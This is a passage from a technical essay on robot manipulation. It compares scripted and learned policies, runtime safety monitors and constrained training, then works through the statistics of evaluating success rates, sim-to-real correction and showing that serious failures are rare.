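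Ambi's figures support the claim that such a combination can do useful work, but not that it can close the data gap. Ambi collected 22 years of data in four years, and at that rate 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years to collect. The recordings also show mostly packages. Like the plan to collect demonstrations, Goldberg's plan depends on rapid growth, although customers would pay for much of it.

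He accepts that end-to-end models trained on data will eventually surpass engineered modules in robotics, and disputes only how soon. He cites "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, to show that such models have already surpassed the best analytic work in AI. A follower of Sutton could answer that companies will have to throw away the modules they write today. This objection is serious for a company that wants to build a general-purpose robot. But a company that has to deliver a mug arm next year can't wait for end-to-end models, and it can keep its recordings when it replaces the modules.

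Modules reduce testing because engineers can test each one separately. The mug list had eight factors with five levels each, or 390,625 combinations. Suppose finding the handle depends on four of them: the size of its opening, its angle, the gap to the next mug and the light. Suppose carrying and hanging the mug depends on the other four, and also on the opening and the gap. Separate tests then cover

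5⁴ + 5⁶ = 625 + 15,625 = 16,250 combinations

and the first 625 need only photographs. When engineers replace the handle detector, they can repeat those 625 and a sample of trials with the whole arm.

Engineers can't skip the whole-arm trials, because the arm can fail even when each module passes its own tests. If they tested the hanging module with exact handle positions, it may miss the peg when the detector's estimate is a few millimetres off. In the system built by Manuelli and colleagues, the camera located the mug correctly, but the gripper then moved it while closing. A better detector can even make the arm perform worse if engineers had adjusted the next module to compensate for the old detector's errors.

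Rules may also become easier to write. In *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Goldberg told Nautilus that people are exploring agentic coding as an alternative to large learned policies for humanoid robots. In agentic coding, an AI system writes and revises a program. Engineers would still have to test the program on the robot.

### A learned policy with a monitor that can veto it

Engineers can also let a policy control the whole task and put a small rule-based program between it and the motors. This program is called a runtime monitor, or a safety shield. For a mug arm that chooses a movement 20 times a second, each step would work like this:

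1. The policy receives the camera images and proposes a movement.
2. The monitor calculates where the arm would go and how fast.
3. It checks the result against its rules, such as a speed limit, a minimum distance from people and a ban on moving towards an occupied peg.
4. If the movement breaks no rule, the monitor passes it to the motors.
5. Otherwise, it sends a fallback command, such as to brake and hold still.

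The monitor has to act before the arm reaches the limit. Suppose the gripper moves at 0.5 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and must stay at least 5 cm from a person. It travels 6.25 cm while braking (0.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.0625 metres) and another 2.5 cm during one time step of delay. The monitor therefore has to intervene when the gripper is about 14 cm from the person, and earlier if the person is moving towards the arm.

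This arrangement makes the tests of the rules much narrower. Engineers can feed the monitor millions of invented movements in software without running the policy or the arm. The results remain valid after they retrain the policy, as long as the monitor and the arm stay the same. Engineers still need real trials to check the brakes and the sensors that the monitor relies on. They also need these trials to measure how often the arm hangs up a mug, because a monitor that vetoes every movement would be safe but would keep the arm from doing its task.

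The most dangerous new failure occurs when the policy and the monitor make the same mistake. Suppose the policy tries to use an occupied peg once in 50 mugs, and the monitor fails to recognise 5% of occupied pegs. If these errors were independent, a collision would occur with 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of mugs. But suppose both programs use the same camera, and glare affects 5% of images. The monitor misses 80% of occupied pegs in glare and 1% otherwise, which still averages about 5%. If half of the policy's mistakes happen in glare, the collision rate is

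0.02 × (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.8%

This is eight times as high, and testing the policy and the monitor separately wouldn't reveal it. Giving the monitor its own sensor, such as a switch on each peg, would help.

The arm can also get stuck. After a veto, the camera sees almost the same scene, so the policy may keep proposing the same movement and the monitor may keep vetoing it indefinitely. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues say in *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming* that shields guarantee compliance by construction but depend heavily on what the engineers already know. They cite a case study of automated driving in which such restrictions made a system so cautious that it could reach a stalemate. Even if the monitor wrongly vetoes only one movement in 10,000, it interrupts about 5% of trials that last 500 steps. Each interruption may also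 put the arm in a position that no demonstration covered.

### Written scenarios as constraints during training

Rules can instead shape the policy while it learns. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022), the same group tried this with a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map and without hitting anything. Its policy is a tiny neural network with nine inputs: seven distances from a laser scanner, plus the distance and direction of the target. At each step, the robot either moves forward or turns 30 degrees left or right.

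With ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot usually reached the target but wasted time. It turned back and forth on the spot, made long turns where short ones would have done, and turned when the target was straight ahead and the path was clear. The researchers removed these habits as follows:

1. They wrote a short program, which they call a scenario, for each unwanted behaviour. It tracks the robot's moves and marks certain next moves as blocked. After a left turn, for example, one scenario blocks right turns until the robot has moved forward.
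2. The robot practised in simulation, and the training program counted a violation whenever the policy chose a blocked move.
3. The training program compared the violations of each rule with a limit, and gave the rule more weight if the policy exceeded it.
4. It adjusted the policy to earn more reward with fewer weighted violations, and repeated the process.

If R is the expected reward, C_k the expected number of violations of rule k, d_k the limit and λ_k the weight, the policy is adjusted to increase

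R − Σ λ_k · (C_k − d_k)

while λ_k rises whenever C_k is above d_k. In its standard form, this method tended to produce policies that obeyed the rules but performed the task poorly. The researchers therefore capped the combined weight of the rules at half of the total, and didn't begin adjusting the weights until the robot had succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 attempts.

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 100 policies with each method. Without the rules, the average policy succeeded in about 87% of attempts, with about 13 back-and-forth turns, 3 excessive turns and 17 unnecessary turns per attempt. With all three rules, success rose to about 95% and the unwanted turns almost disappeared. Since they also mention policies that reached about 95% without rules, the rules may mainly have made poor training runs less common. A simpler method, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each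 rule violation, was hard to tune because small penalties left many violations and large ones reduced success.

The group then used a verification program that searches all possible inputs for a violation. They gave it 60 policies trained with rules and 60 trained without, all with success rates of at least 85%.

| Rule | Proved to comply, trained without rules | Proved to comply, trained with rules | Violation found despite training with rules |
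|---|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turns | 0 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| No turns over 180 degrees | 0 of 60 | 41 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| No turning when the path is clear | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |

For the other policies trained with rules, the program reached its 36-hour time limit without an answer. It found violations of the first and third rules in all 60 policies trained without rules. It found violations of the second rule in 51 of them and ran out of time on the rest. A proof is stronger evidence than any number of trials of the same rule, but only as far as the rule and the mathematical description of the inputs are right. A proof is also much harder to get for a robot with cameras, because three colour images of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 2.8 million numbers, and the search sometimes ran out of time with only nine numbers.

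For most robots, then, training with constraints means testers are likely to find fewer faults, but it removes few tests. Engineers have to check that the policy follows the rules every time they retrain it, on hardware as well as in simulation, because the rules are no longer a separate program they can test once. Corsi and colleagues ran their policies on a real robot and found similar behaviour, but their three rules concern wasted movement rather than danger.

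Rules and rewards can also conflict, and a policy may then become too cautious to do its job. Rules about sequences of moves are another problem because the robot's nine inputs don't include its previous move, so the same inputs can occur when a right turn is allowed and when it is blocked. The method may also work poorly for rules that the robot rarely breaks in training, because it gets little feedback about them. This applies to many safety rules, so it makes sense to keep a monitor for them even after training with constraints. The training should also make the monitor's vetoes less frequent.

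### Choosing for the mug arm

If the arm works in a factory that makes one type of mug, with a fixed rack and constant light, a script is the better choice. The engineers can test almost every combination that occurs, and the arm would learn little from demonstrations that the engineers couldn't write down. In a café with dozens of mug shapes, they should use learning to find the handle and choose a grasp. They can still script the carrying, because the geometry is the same once the arm has located the handle.

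How much the engineers can leave to the learned part depends on how bad a failure would be. An arm that hangs 100 mugs a day with 99% success drops about one a day, which a café might accept if someone is there to sweep up. According to The Robot Report, Generalist concedes that some tasks need more than 99% success to be useful. Hitting a person's hand once in 100 mugs would be unacceptable, so a monitor with its own sensor should enforce the distance and speed limits, whatever controls the rest of the arm.

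The choice also depends on whether the engineers can state the correct behaviour. "Don't use an occupied peg" is easy to state and check, so it should be a rule. Separating two mugs whose handles have hooked together is hard to describe, but a person can demonstrate it. Sometimes engineers can state the result without knowing how to achieve it. For example, a camera or a switch can check whether a mug is hanging by its handle, so the arm can practise by reinforcement learning with automatic scoring. "Hang the mugs neatly" provides neither a rule nor an automatic score, so a person will have to judge those trials.

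## Measuring how well a learned policy works

Once the engineers have trained a policy for the mug arm, they have to run trials to find out how often it hangs up a mug. Checking how closely the policy predicts the movements in recordings kept out of training takes no robot time, but a small difference in this prediction error can accompany a large difference in success. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a towel-folding policy, one saved early in training and one saved later. The later version's prediction error was only 16% lower, yet it folded the towel in 92% of trials, compared with 56% for the earlier version.

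### Setting up a fair test

A fair test takes six steps:

1. Write down what counts as success, including the time limit.
2. Draw the starting conditions at random from a written description of the situations that matter.
3. If there are several policies to compare, run them in random order.
4. Where possible, keep the operator from knowing which policy is running.
5. Choose the number of trials, or a rule for stopping, before the first trial.
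6. Report the number of trials and an interval along with the success rate.

The success criterion needs more detail than "the mug is hanging by its handle". It should say how long the mug must hang there, such as five seconds, and whether the arm may drop it and try again. A trial that the operator stops for safety should count as a failure, and the engineers should decide this before they know which policy's score it would lower.

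Judging success only by the final state can hide mistakes made along the way. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated robot that completed its task even though it dropped a milk jug short of a bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake. The RoboLab software therefore counts dropped objects, wrong grasps and collisions separately from success.

Random starting conditions matter because an operator who picks the conditions by hand will drift towards convenient ones. In one experiment by Snyder and colleagues, a robot had to put a carrot on a plate. The carrot started in one of three places with equal probability, and there was a 20% chance that other objects lay nearby. Because these probabilities were explicit, the researchers could raise the chance of clutter to 40% and test whether it made the robot perform worse.

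If the engineers test the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, changes in the light or wear on the gripper can look like a difference between the policies. Picking the policy at random before each trial, as Lin and colleagues did, avoids this. An operator who knows that the new policy is running may also place the mug a little more carefully or count a doubtful result as a success. Blinding, or hiding which policy is running, deals with this bias. It isn't always possible, since a policy may move in a recognisable way, but a second person can judge the final state from a photograph.

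There is another trap for teams that train many versions and report the best. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and each gets ten trials. The chance that at least one of them scores ten out of ten is

1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.68

The winner needs a new set of trials, because the trials that selected it make it look better than it is.

### How many trials a success rate needs

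A success rate from a few trials can be far from the true rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For n trials and a success rate p, the interval extends on either side by roughly

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a policy succeeds in half of its trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends about 31 percentage points either side of the estimate after ten trials, and about 10 points after a hundred. To halve the interval's width, engineers need four times as many trials.

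The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If all ten trials succeed, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the policy could never fail. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution avoids this:

| Trials | 50% succeeded | 90% succeeded | All succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19–81% | 55–100% | 69–100% |
| 50 | 36–64% | 78–97% | 93–100% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 82–95% | 96–100% |

A perfect score in ten trials is therefore compatible with an arm that drops three mugs in ten. (The next section covers how to show that failures are very rare.)

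Comparing two policies takes more trials, because both success rates are uncertain. If one policy's true rate is 80% and the other's is 90%, and each gets ten trials, the worse policy scores higher about one time in six and ties about one time in five. Engineers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally good policies, and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For true rates p₁ and p₂, each policy then needs about

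n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials, where 7.85 comes from those two percentages. For 80% against 90%, this gives

7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 ≈ 196

or about 200 trials per policy. At two minutes each, testing both policies takes 13 hours. For 85% against 90%, each policy needs about 680 trials, and the test takes 45 hours. A gap of 40 points, such as 50% against 90%, takes only about 17 trials per policy.

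The usual few dozen trials are enough to detect large improvements. Running so few becomes a problem as policies get better, because the improvements still possible are smaller. If a policy already succeeds 95% of the time, another can beat it by at most five percentage points.

### Why new mugs count for more than new trials

These calculations assume that the trials are independent draws from the situations the claim covers. If the engineers claim that the arm can hang mugs it has never seen, those situations involve many different mugs, so 20 trials with the same mug aren't 20 independent draws from them.

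Suppose the arm's average success rate over all mug designs is 80%, but its rate for a particular design varies around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the engineers test m designs with k trials each, the variance of their estimate is

(variance between designs) / m + (variance within a design) / (m · k)

With these numbers, the variance between designs is 0.04 and the average variance within a design is 0.12.

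| Designs | Trials per design | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 9.6 points |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 9.1 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |

Running five times as many trials on the same five mugs barely reduces the error, because more trials per mug reduce only the second term. Spreading the original 100 trials over 50 mugs cuts the error by more than half. An interval that treats all 500 trials as independent would be misleadingly narrow, because it would use a standard error of only 1.8 points.

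In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a policy on 60 unfamiliar objects, placing each in five positions. They correctly treated the average of each object's five scores as one observation, so they calculated the interval from 60 observations, not 300.

The same applies to starting positions and kitchens. In the towel experiment above, Snyder and colleagues chose five starting arrangements and repeated each ten times. The 50 trials are good evidence that the later version was better on those five arrangements, but weaker evidence about all the ways a towel can lie on a table.

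### What researchers report

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robots that learn to use multi-fingered hands. Only 70 state how many trials their success rates are based on, so readers can't calculate an interval for the other 43. Ninety-eight papers give a success criterion, but no two use the same one. One paper counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires only half a second in simulation. Two success rates for "grasping" may therefore measure quite different abilities.

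These counts are one researcher's reading of the papers, and Abuelsamen warns that they are lower bounds because he may have missed some figures. But other researchers also describe the usual samples as small. Snyder and colleagues put them at 10 to 60 trials per setting, and Badithela and colleagues at 20 to 40.

In a more careful 2025 study, Toyota Research Institute compared large behaviour models, which are policies trained on many tasks at once, with policies trained on a single task. According to Badithela and colleagues, the study combined side-by-side tests on real robots with many simulated trials and a thorough statistical analysis.

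*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the results for ten long tasks, such as cutting an apple and clearing a counter. For each task, the Toyota researchers had compared a broadly trained policy, given extra training for the task, with one trained only on that task. They ran each policy 50 times on each of five hardware tasks and 200 times on each of five simulated tasks, for a total of 500 real and 2,000 simulated trials. Before testing each task, they wrote a partial-credit scale for it with six to eight levels.

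Fifty trials per policy is a lot for this field, but by the formula above, it is only enough to reliably detect gaps of about 27 percentage points or more when success rates are near 50%. With 200 simulated trials, the detectable gap falls to about 14 points.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

The formula for the number of trials requires engineers to guess the gap between the policies, which is what they want to measure. If their guess is too small, they run more trials than they need, and if it is too large, the test ends without an answer.

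Each time engineers check for a significant difference before deciding whether to run more trials, they add another chance of a false alarm. If two policies are equally good and the engineers run an ordinary 5% test after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials, stopping at the first significant result, they will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time.

A sequential test lets them check after every trial while keeping the total risk at 5%. The one that Snyder and colleagues published in 2025, called STEP, works as follows:

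1. The engineers choose the acceptable risk of a false alarm and the largest number of trials they would run, say 5% and 200 per policy.
2. A program lists every possible pair of success counts after each number of trials.
3. It calculates how likely each pair would be if the policies were equally good, and repeats this for many success rates between 0 and 1.
4. It marks as many pairs as possible as stopping points, while keeping the accumulated risk of a false alarm after n trials below 5% × n / 200.
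5. The engineers run both policies once, look up the two counts, and stop or continue.

In the towel experiment, STEP would have stopped after 21 or 23 trials per policy, depending on whether the maximum was 200 or 500. More than half of the 50 trials per policy were unnecessary. In another experiment, a cleaning policy succeeded in 82% of trials with a white towel and 40% with a green one, and STEP needed 14 or 18 trials with each towel.

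Sequential tests still need many trials to detect small differences. With the carrot, success was 68% when clutter was rare and 59% when it was more common, and STEP couldn't distinguish the two rates after 100 trials each. It also couldn't distinguish that 68% from another policy's 76%. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting gaps of this size would require allowing for about 500 trials per policy. They stress that an undecided test doesn't show that the policies are equally good.

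### Counting partial success

STEP compares two policies using only whether each trial succeeded or failed. On a hard task, most trials of both policies may fail, and a pair of failures gives no information about which policy is better, even if the arm carried the mug to the peg under one policy and never touched it under the other.

In 2026, Snyder and colleagues extended sequential testing to graded scores with a method called N-SCORE. It resembles a series of bets that the new policy is better. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

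1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where scores run from 0 to 1, and ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the stake is at risk. The program can adjust ξ as results come in, but has to choose it before each pair. The test ends when the stake reaches 20.

If the new policy is no better than the old one, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, which gives the 5% limit. With ξ = 0.5, a success for the new policy and a failure for the old one multiply the stake by 1.5, so eight such results in a row take it past 20 (1.5⁸ ≈ 26). With a graded score of 0.75 for reaching the peg, the stake can also change when both policies fail. If the new policy reaches the peg and the old one never grasps the mug, the stake is multiplied by 1.375.

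On the Toyota data, the savings were large. The figures below count an undecided task as if it had used every available trial.

| Method | Simulated trials | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure only | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, graded scores | 598 | 286 |

On hardware, STEP found a difference in only two of the five tasks. N-SCORE found one in four.

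But the two methods measure different things. Suppose the old policy hangs half the mugs and never touches the rest, while the new policy carries every mug to the peg and always drops it. The old policy's average score is 0.5 and the new one's is 0.75. N-SCORE would correctly show that the new policy makes more progress, although it never hangs a mug. Graded scores are most useful during development, for checking whether a change to the policy helped. Engineers need the success rate to tell a café how many mugs the robot will hang.

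### Choosing the most informative conditions

The tests above compare policies. Sometimes engineers have a single policy and want to map which parts of the table, camera positions and heights it works for. Random trials may repeat easy positions and leave a difficult corner of the table untested.

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, let a program choose the conditions. First they collected a complete set of answers. A robot arm performed three tasks with the object in up to 121 positions, at three table heights and with three camera positions. Some combinations were out of reach, which left 2,331. They ran every one, at about a minute each, and graded the result. Then they used the recorded results to simulate a tester with a budget of 100 trials:

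1. The tester runs 30 combinations chosen at random.
2. A statistical model predicts the score of every combination and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. The program picks the combination whose result should be most informative.
4. The tester runs it, and the program updates the model and repeats the last two steps.

This method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best accuracy that random selection reached within 100. Its results also varied less from run to run, which matters because a real tester usually runs the evaluation only once.

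The map showed that the policy depended most on the object's position, somewhat less on the camera and least on the table height. Liao and colleagues point out that this ranking reflects how much they varied each factor. The unfamiliar table height was only an inch from the familiar ones, while the unfamiliar camera position was about two and a half feet away.

On a real robot, the savings could be smaller. The simulated tester could switch freely between table heights, but a real one has to adjust the table. An arm may also succeed once and fail the next time under the same conditions. Liao and colleagues treated this variation as negligible because the policy had behaved consistently when they repeated conditions, but not every policy would.

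As with fault-finding trials, engineers can't use the plain average of the chosen trials as a success rate. They have to weight the model's predictions for all conditions by the operational profile. If they only want the average success rate, random trials are simpler and don't depend on the model being right.

### Sharing trials between laboratories

A single laboratory has few rooms and objects, so its results may not hold elsewhere. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) spread testing across seven universities that owned the same type of robot arm.

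An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and doesn't learn which they are. The evaluator sets up any scene, makes up any task, and runs the policies one after the other from nearly the same starting conditions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better, and explains why. Conditions have to match only within a pair, so laboratories don't need to reproduce each other's scenes. Laboratories earn a credit for each comparison they run and can use it to have their own policies tested.

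To turn the preferences into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues started from a model that statisticians also use for chess players. Each policy has an ability θ, and

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

A computer finds the policy abilities that best fit the recorded preferences. A policy whose ability is 1 higher than another's would win about 73% of their comparisons. The statistical model also includes terms for task difficulty, because when two policies both fail a very hard task, the result gives little evidence about which is better.

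The method was tested on seven policies with 612 paired comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials and gave a reference ranking. Rankings from the paired comparisons matched this reference much better than those from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. The paired rankings were already good after about 100 comparisons.

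The study design slightly favours RoboArena, because the paired comparisons and the reference came from the same scenes, while the conventional evaluation used different ones. The result is still plausible, because a fixed set of 17 tasks, like a test with five mugs, covers only a few of the situations a robot could face.

A good overall ranking also doesn't establish every difference between the policies in it. When Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to four policies from RoboArena, it needed 1,419 trials to separate them all. An older sequential method couldn't separate two of the four even with all 641 available trials.

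For the mug arm, RoboArena could help the engineers choose a general policy to start from. They can't use it to estimate how many mugs the arm will drop, because the evaluators' tasks don't follow a café's operational profile, and the best policy in a ranking may still fail often. Atreya and colleagues note that letting evaluators choose their scenes freely makes it hard to study one factor at a time, such as the camera angle. They haven't tested what happens if an evaluator deliberately submits false results.

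### How far to trust a simulator

Engineers can't simply replace real trials with thousands of simulated ones because of the sim-to-real gap. Simulated camera images look slightly wrong, simulated friction is inaccurate, and a policy can be sensitive to both errors.

Researchers often measure the gap by the correlation between simulated and real scores, which is 1 if real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones and 0 if there is no linear relation. Yang and colleagues ran policies trained only on real data through 120 simulated tasks. Four of the policies also had RoboArena scores, and the simulator ranked those four in the same order as RoboArena did. This is encouraging, but four policies can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. The correlation between the scores was 0.68. In the *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the robotics company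 X Square Robot claims a correlation of 0.84 for its own simulator.

Simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If every policy scores exactly 20 percentage points higher in simulation than on the real robot, the correlation is 1. That simulator would correctly show which of two mug policies is better, but it would underestimate how many mugs the chosen one will drop.

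### Correcting simulated results with real trials

Badithela and colleagues developed a method called SureSim that corrects this kind of error. The engineers run the policy in simulation under many conditions, then repeat a random sample of these conditions on the real robot. The estimate is

(average simulated score) + (average of real score − simulated score in the repeated conditions)

Suppose the mug arm scores 0.90 on average over 2,000 simulated mugs. The engineers test 60 of the same mugs on the real arm. On these 60, the real average is 0.72 and the simulated average is 0.88, so the simulated score is too high by 0.16. The corrected estimate for all 2,000 mugs is 0.90 − 0.16 = 0.74. This is slightly higher than the real average of 0.72 because the simulated arm scored slightly lower on the 60 mugs than on the full 2,000.

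With many simulated trials, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term. The method therefore helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If both kinds of score have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the differences is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

This variance is below σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. When the two are uncorrelated, it is 2σ², because the correction adds the simulator's noise to that of the real trials. The engineers would then get a better estimate by ignoring the simulator.

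The experiments fit this reasonably well. Badithela and colleagues collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. The additional simulated trials used models of other objects from an existing library.

One policy, which had learned to put a tomato on a plate, was tested on the other objects. The correlation was 0.72, and SureSim saved just over 25% of the real trials needed for an equally narrow interval. A general policy was also tested on putting objects in a box. With objects starting in any of four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was a little over 20%. Without the fourth position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared.

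Both results came from the same robot, policy and simulator. The simulator could predict that trials at the fourth position would go worse, because that position was hard both in reality and in simulation, but it couldn't predict the smaller differences among the three easier positions. This suggests that a simulator may become less useful as a policy improves, because fewer obviously hard conditions remain.

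More simulated trials don't solve this. For the general policy with four positions, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 additional simulations, because the 60 real observations limited how narrow it could get. Engineers should run a small batch of paired trials and check the correlation before they spend months building a larger simulation. They should also make the pairs as comparable as possible. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and on the real robot, and replaced each simulated trial's result with an average over 20 slightly different starting positions.

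An alternative, the control variate method, gives the simulator less weight when the correlation is low. But Badithela and colleagues found that its intervals could miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows, which is a serious problem when there are few real trials.

### Checking a simulated failure rate

Sometimes engineers can't repeat the same conditions in simulation and in the real world. Driverless-car companies, for example, have records from the road and a separate set of simulated scenarios. They can still check whether problems are equally common in both.

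In a worked example from Zhao and colleagues' paper on statistical foundations, introduced earlier, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They put the probability that the simulator agrees with reality at 0.83, below the required 0.95.

A tolerance of two percentage points reproduces their figure. The observed difference is 1.15 points, and its standard error is

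√(0.034 × 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0088

or 0.88 points. The limit of two points is therefore (2 − 1.15) / 0.88 ≈ 0.97 standard errors above the observed difference, and a normal distribution has 83% of its probability below that.

The data are too few to show that the simulator is right, but failing this check doesn't prove that it is wrong. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real scenarios, so even unlimited simulations would raise the probability only to about 0.85. If the two rates stayed the same, the company would need about 2,100 real scenarios to reach 0.95. The tolerance matters too. When the real rate is 3.4%, a simulator could miss more than half of the near-misses and still be within two percentage points.

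Passing the check would also be weaker evidence than a high correlation between paired trials. A simulator could produce near-misses at the right rate but under the wrong conditions, for example at night, while the real ones happen in rain. Engineers who used it to decide what to repair would work on the wrong problem.

### Video models as simulators

Engineers could test a policy in a learned video model instead of modelling every object for a conventional simulation. The video model starts from a photograph or a written description, takes the movement the policy proposes, and generates the camera image that should follow. The policy responds to that image, and the process repeats until the trial ends.

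Badithela and colleagues consider this promising but warn that such models still hallucinate and struggle to reproduce real physics. A typical error with the mug arm might be a handle that passes through the peg and ends up hanging on it, turning a failure into a success. In 2025, they left it to future work to measure how well these models agree with real robots trial by trial. A year later, Snyder and colleagues still thought the sim-to-real gap made rigorous comparisons from such models difficult.

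SureSim's correction doesn't depend on how the simulated scores are produced, so engineers could also apply it to a video model. They would test the policy on the same 60 mugs in generated video and on the real arm, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. They should include plenty of mugs that the real arm drops, because many robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a video model trained on them may have had too few examples of failure to predict one.

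## Showing that serious failures are rare enough for release

A few hundred trials can show that the mug arm hangs nine mugs in ten. Before releasing it, the engineers also have to show that it almost never does serious harm, such as striking someone's hand. If the arm has done no serious harm in testing, their evidence is the number of trials they have run.

### The rule of three

The engineers can reuse the earlier calculation for rare situations, with a serious failure in place of the situation. If such a failure has probability p in each trial, and they accept a 5% risk that an arm this bad gets through by luck, the number of failure-free trials they need is

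n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claim about the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| below 1 in a million | about 3 million | 100,000 hours, or over 11 years without a break |

The failure rate the engineers need depends on how many arms they plan to sell. If an arm hangs 100 mugs a day and hits a hand once in a million mugs, it will hit a hand about once in 27 years, but a thousand such arms will together hit one about every ten days.

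The test also rejects many good arms. An arm that fails once in 200 trials on average has half the failure rate that the 1% claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, an arm would have to fail less than once in 5,800 trials. The engineers can decide beforehand to tolerate a failure or two, but the 1% claim then requires 473 trials if they allow one failure, or 628 if they allow two.

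The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the robot doesn't change, and that test conditions match use. The second assumption is especially awkward for learned policies. If the engineers retrain the policy every week, they strictly have to restart the count each time. One arm running day and night completes 5,040 trials a week, so the team could never support a claim that the failure rate is much below 0.06%. The third assumption fails if nobody comes near the arm during testing, because even 3 million trials would then give no evidence of how it behaves around hands.

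### Applying the rule to cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applies the rule to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

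The 275 million miles is a minimum. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human one, then by Kalra and Paddock's method, 5 billion miles would give the company only about an even chance of proving that it is lower. Injuries are much more common, so the equivalent minimum for them is under 4 million miles.

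The 2017 paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* puts the minimum test distance for deaths at 30 million miles, about a ninth of the RAND figure. A factor of three arises because the paper assumes one fatal accident per million hours of human driving, while the RAND rate works out at about one death per three million hours at the same speed. The other factor of three comes from using 1/p miles instead of 3/p, where p is the human rate per mile. After 1/p miles, a car as dangerous as a human driver would still have a 37% chance of having had no fatal accident.

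Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher, defended the RAND conclusion in a mailing-list discussion in December 2025. Strigini explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the argument assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, and that driving is the only evidence of safety. Companies can try to avoid the conclusion by presenting other evidence, but they then have to show how strong that evidence is.

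### The limits found in 1993

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems, such as flight controls, that are allowed to fail only about once in a billion hours. A billion hours is 114,000 years, and by the rule of three, a system would have to run for three times that long without failing to show such a low rate with 95% confidence.

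They also considered getting around the problem by running several separately written programs and letting them vote. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, all three will rarely fail together. But nobody can assume independence, and showing it by experiment takes about as much testing as showing the original claim. The mug arm had the same difficulty when its policy and monitor relied on the same camera.

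Bev Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a system has run for t hours without a failure, and beforehand every failure rate seemed equally plausible. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives

probability of no failure in the next s hours = t / (t + s)

When s = t, this probability is one half. After 3,000 clean trials, the mug arm has an even chance of completing another 3,000 without a failure, and a one in eleven chance of completing another 30,000. The engineers can be confident of a much longer clean run only if they had good reasons for confidence before testing began.

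### What earlier evidence can add

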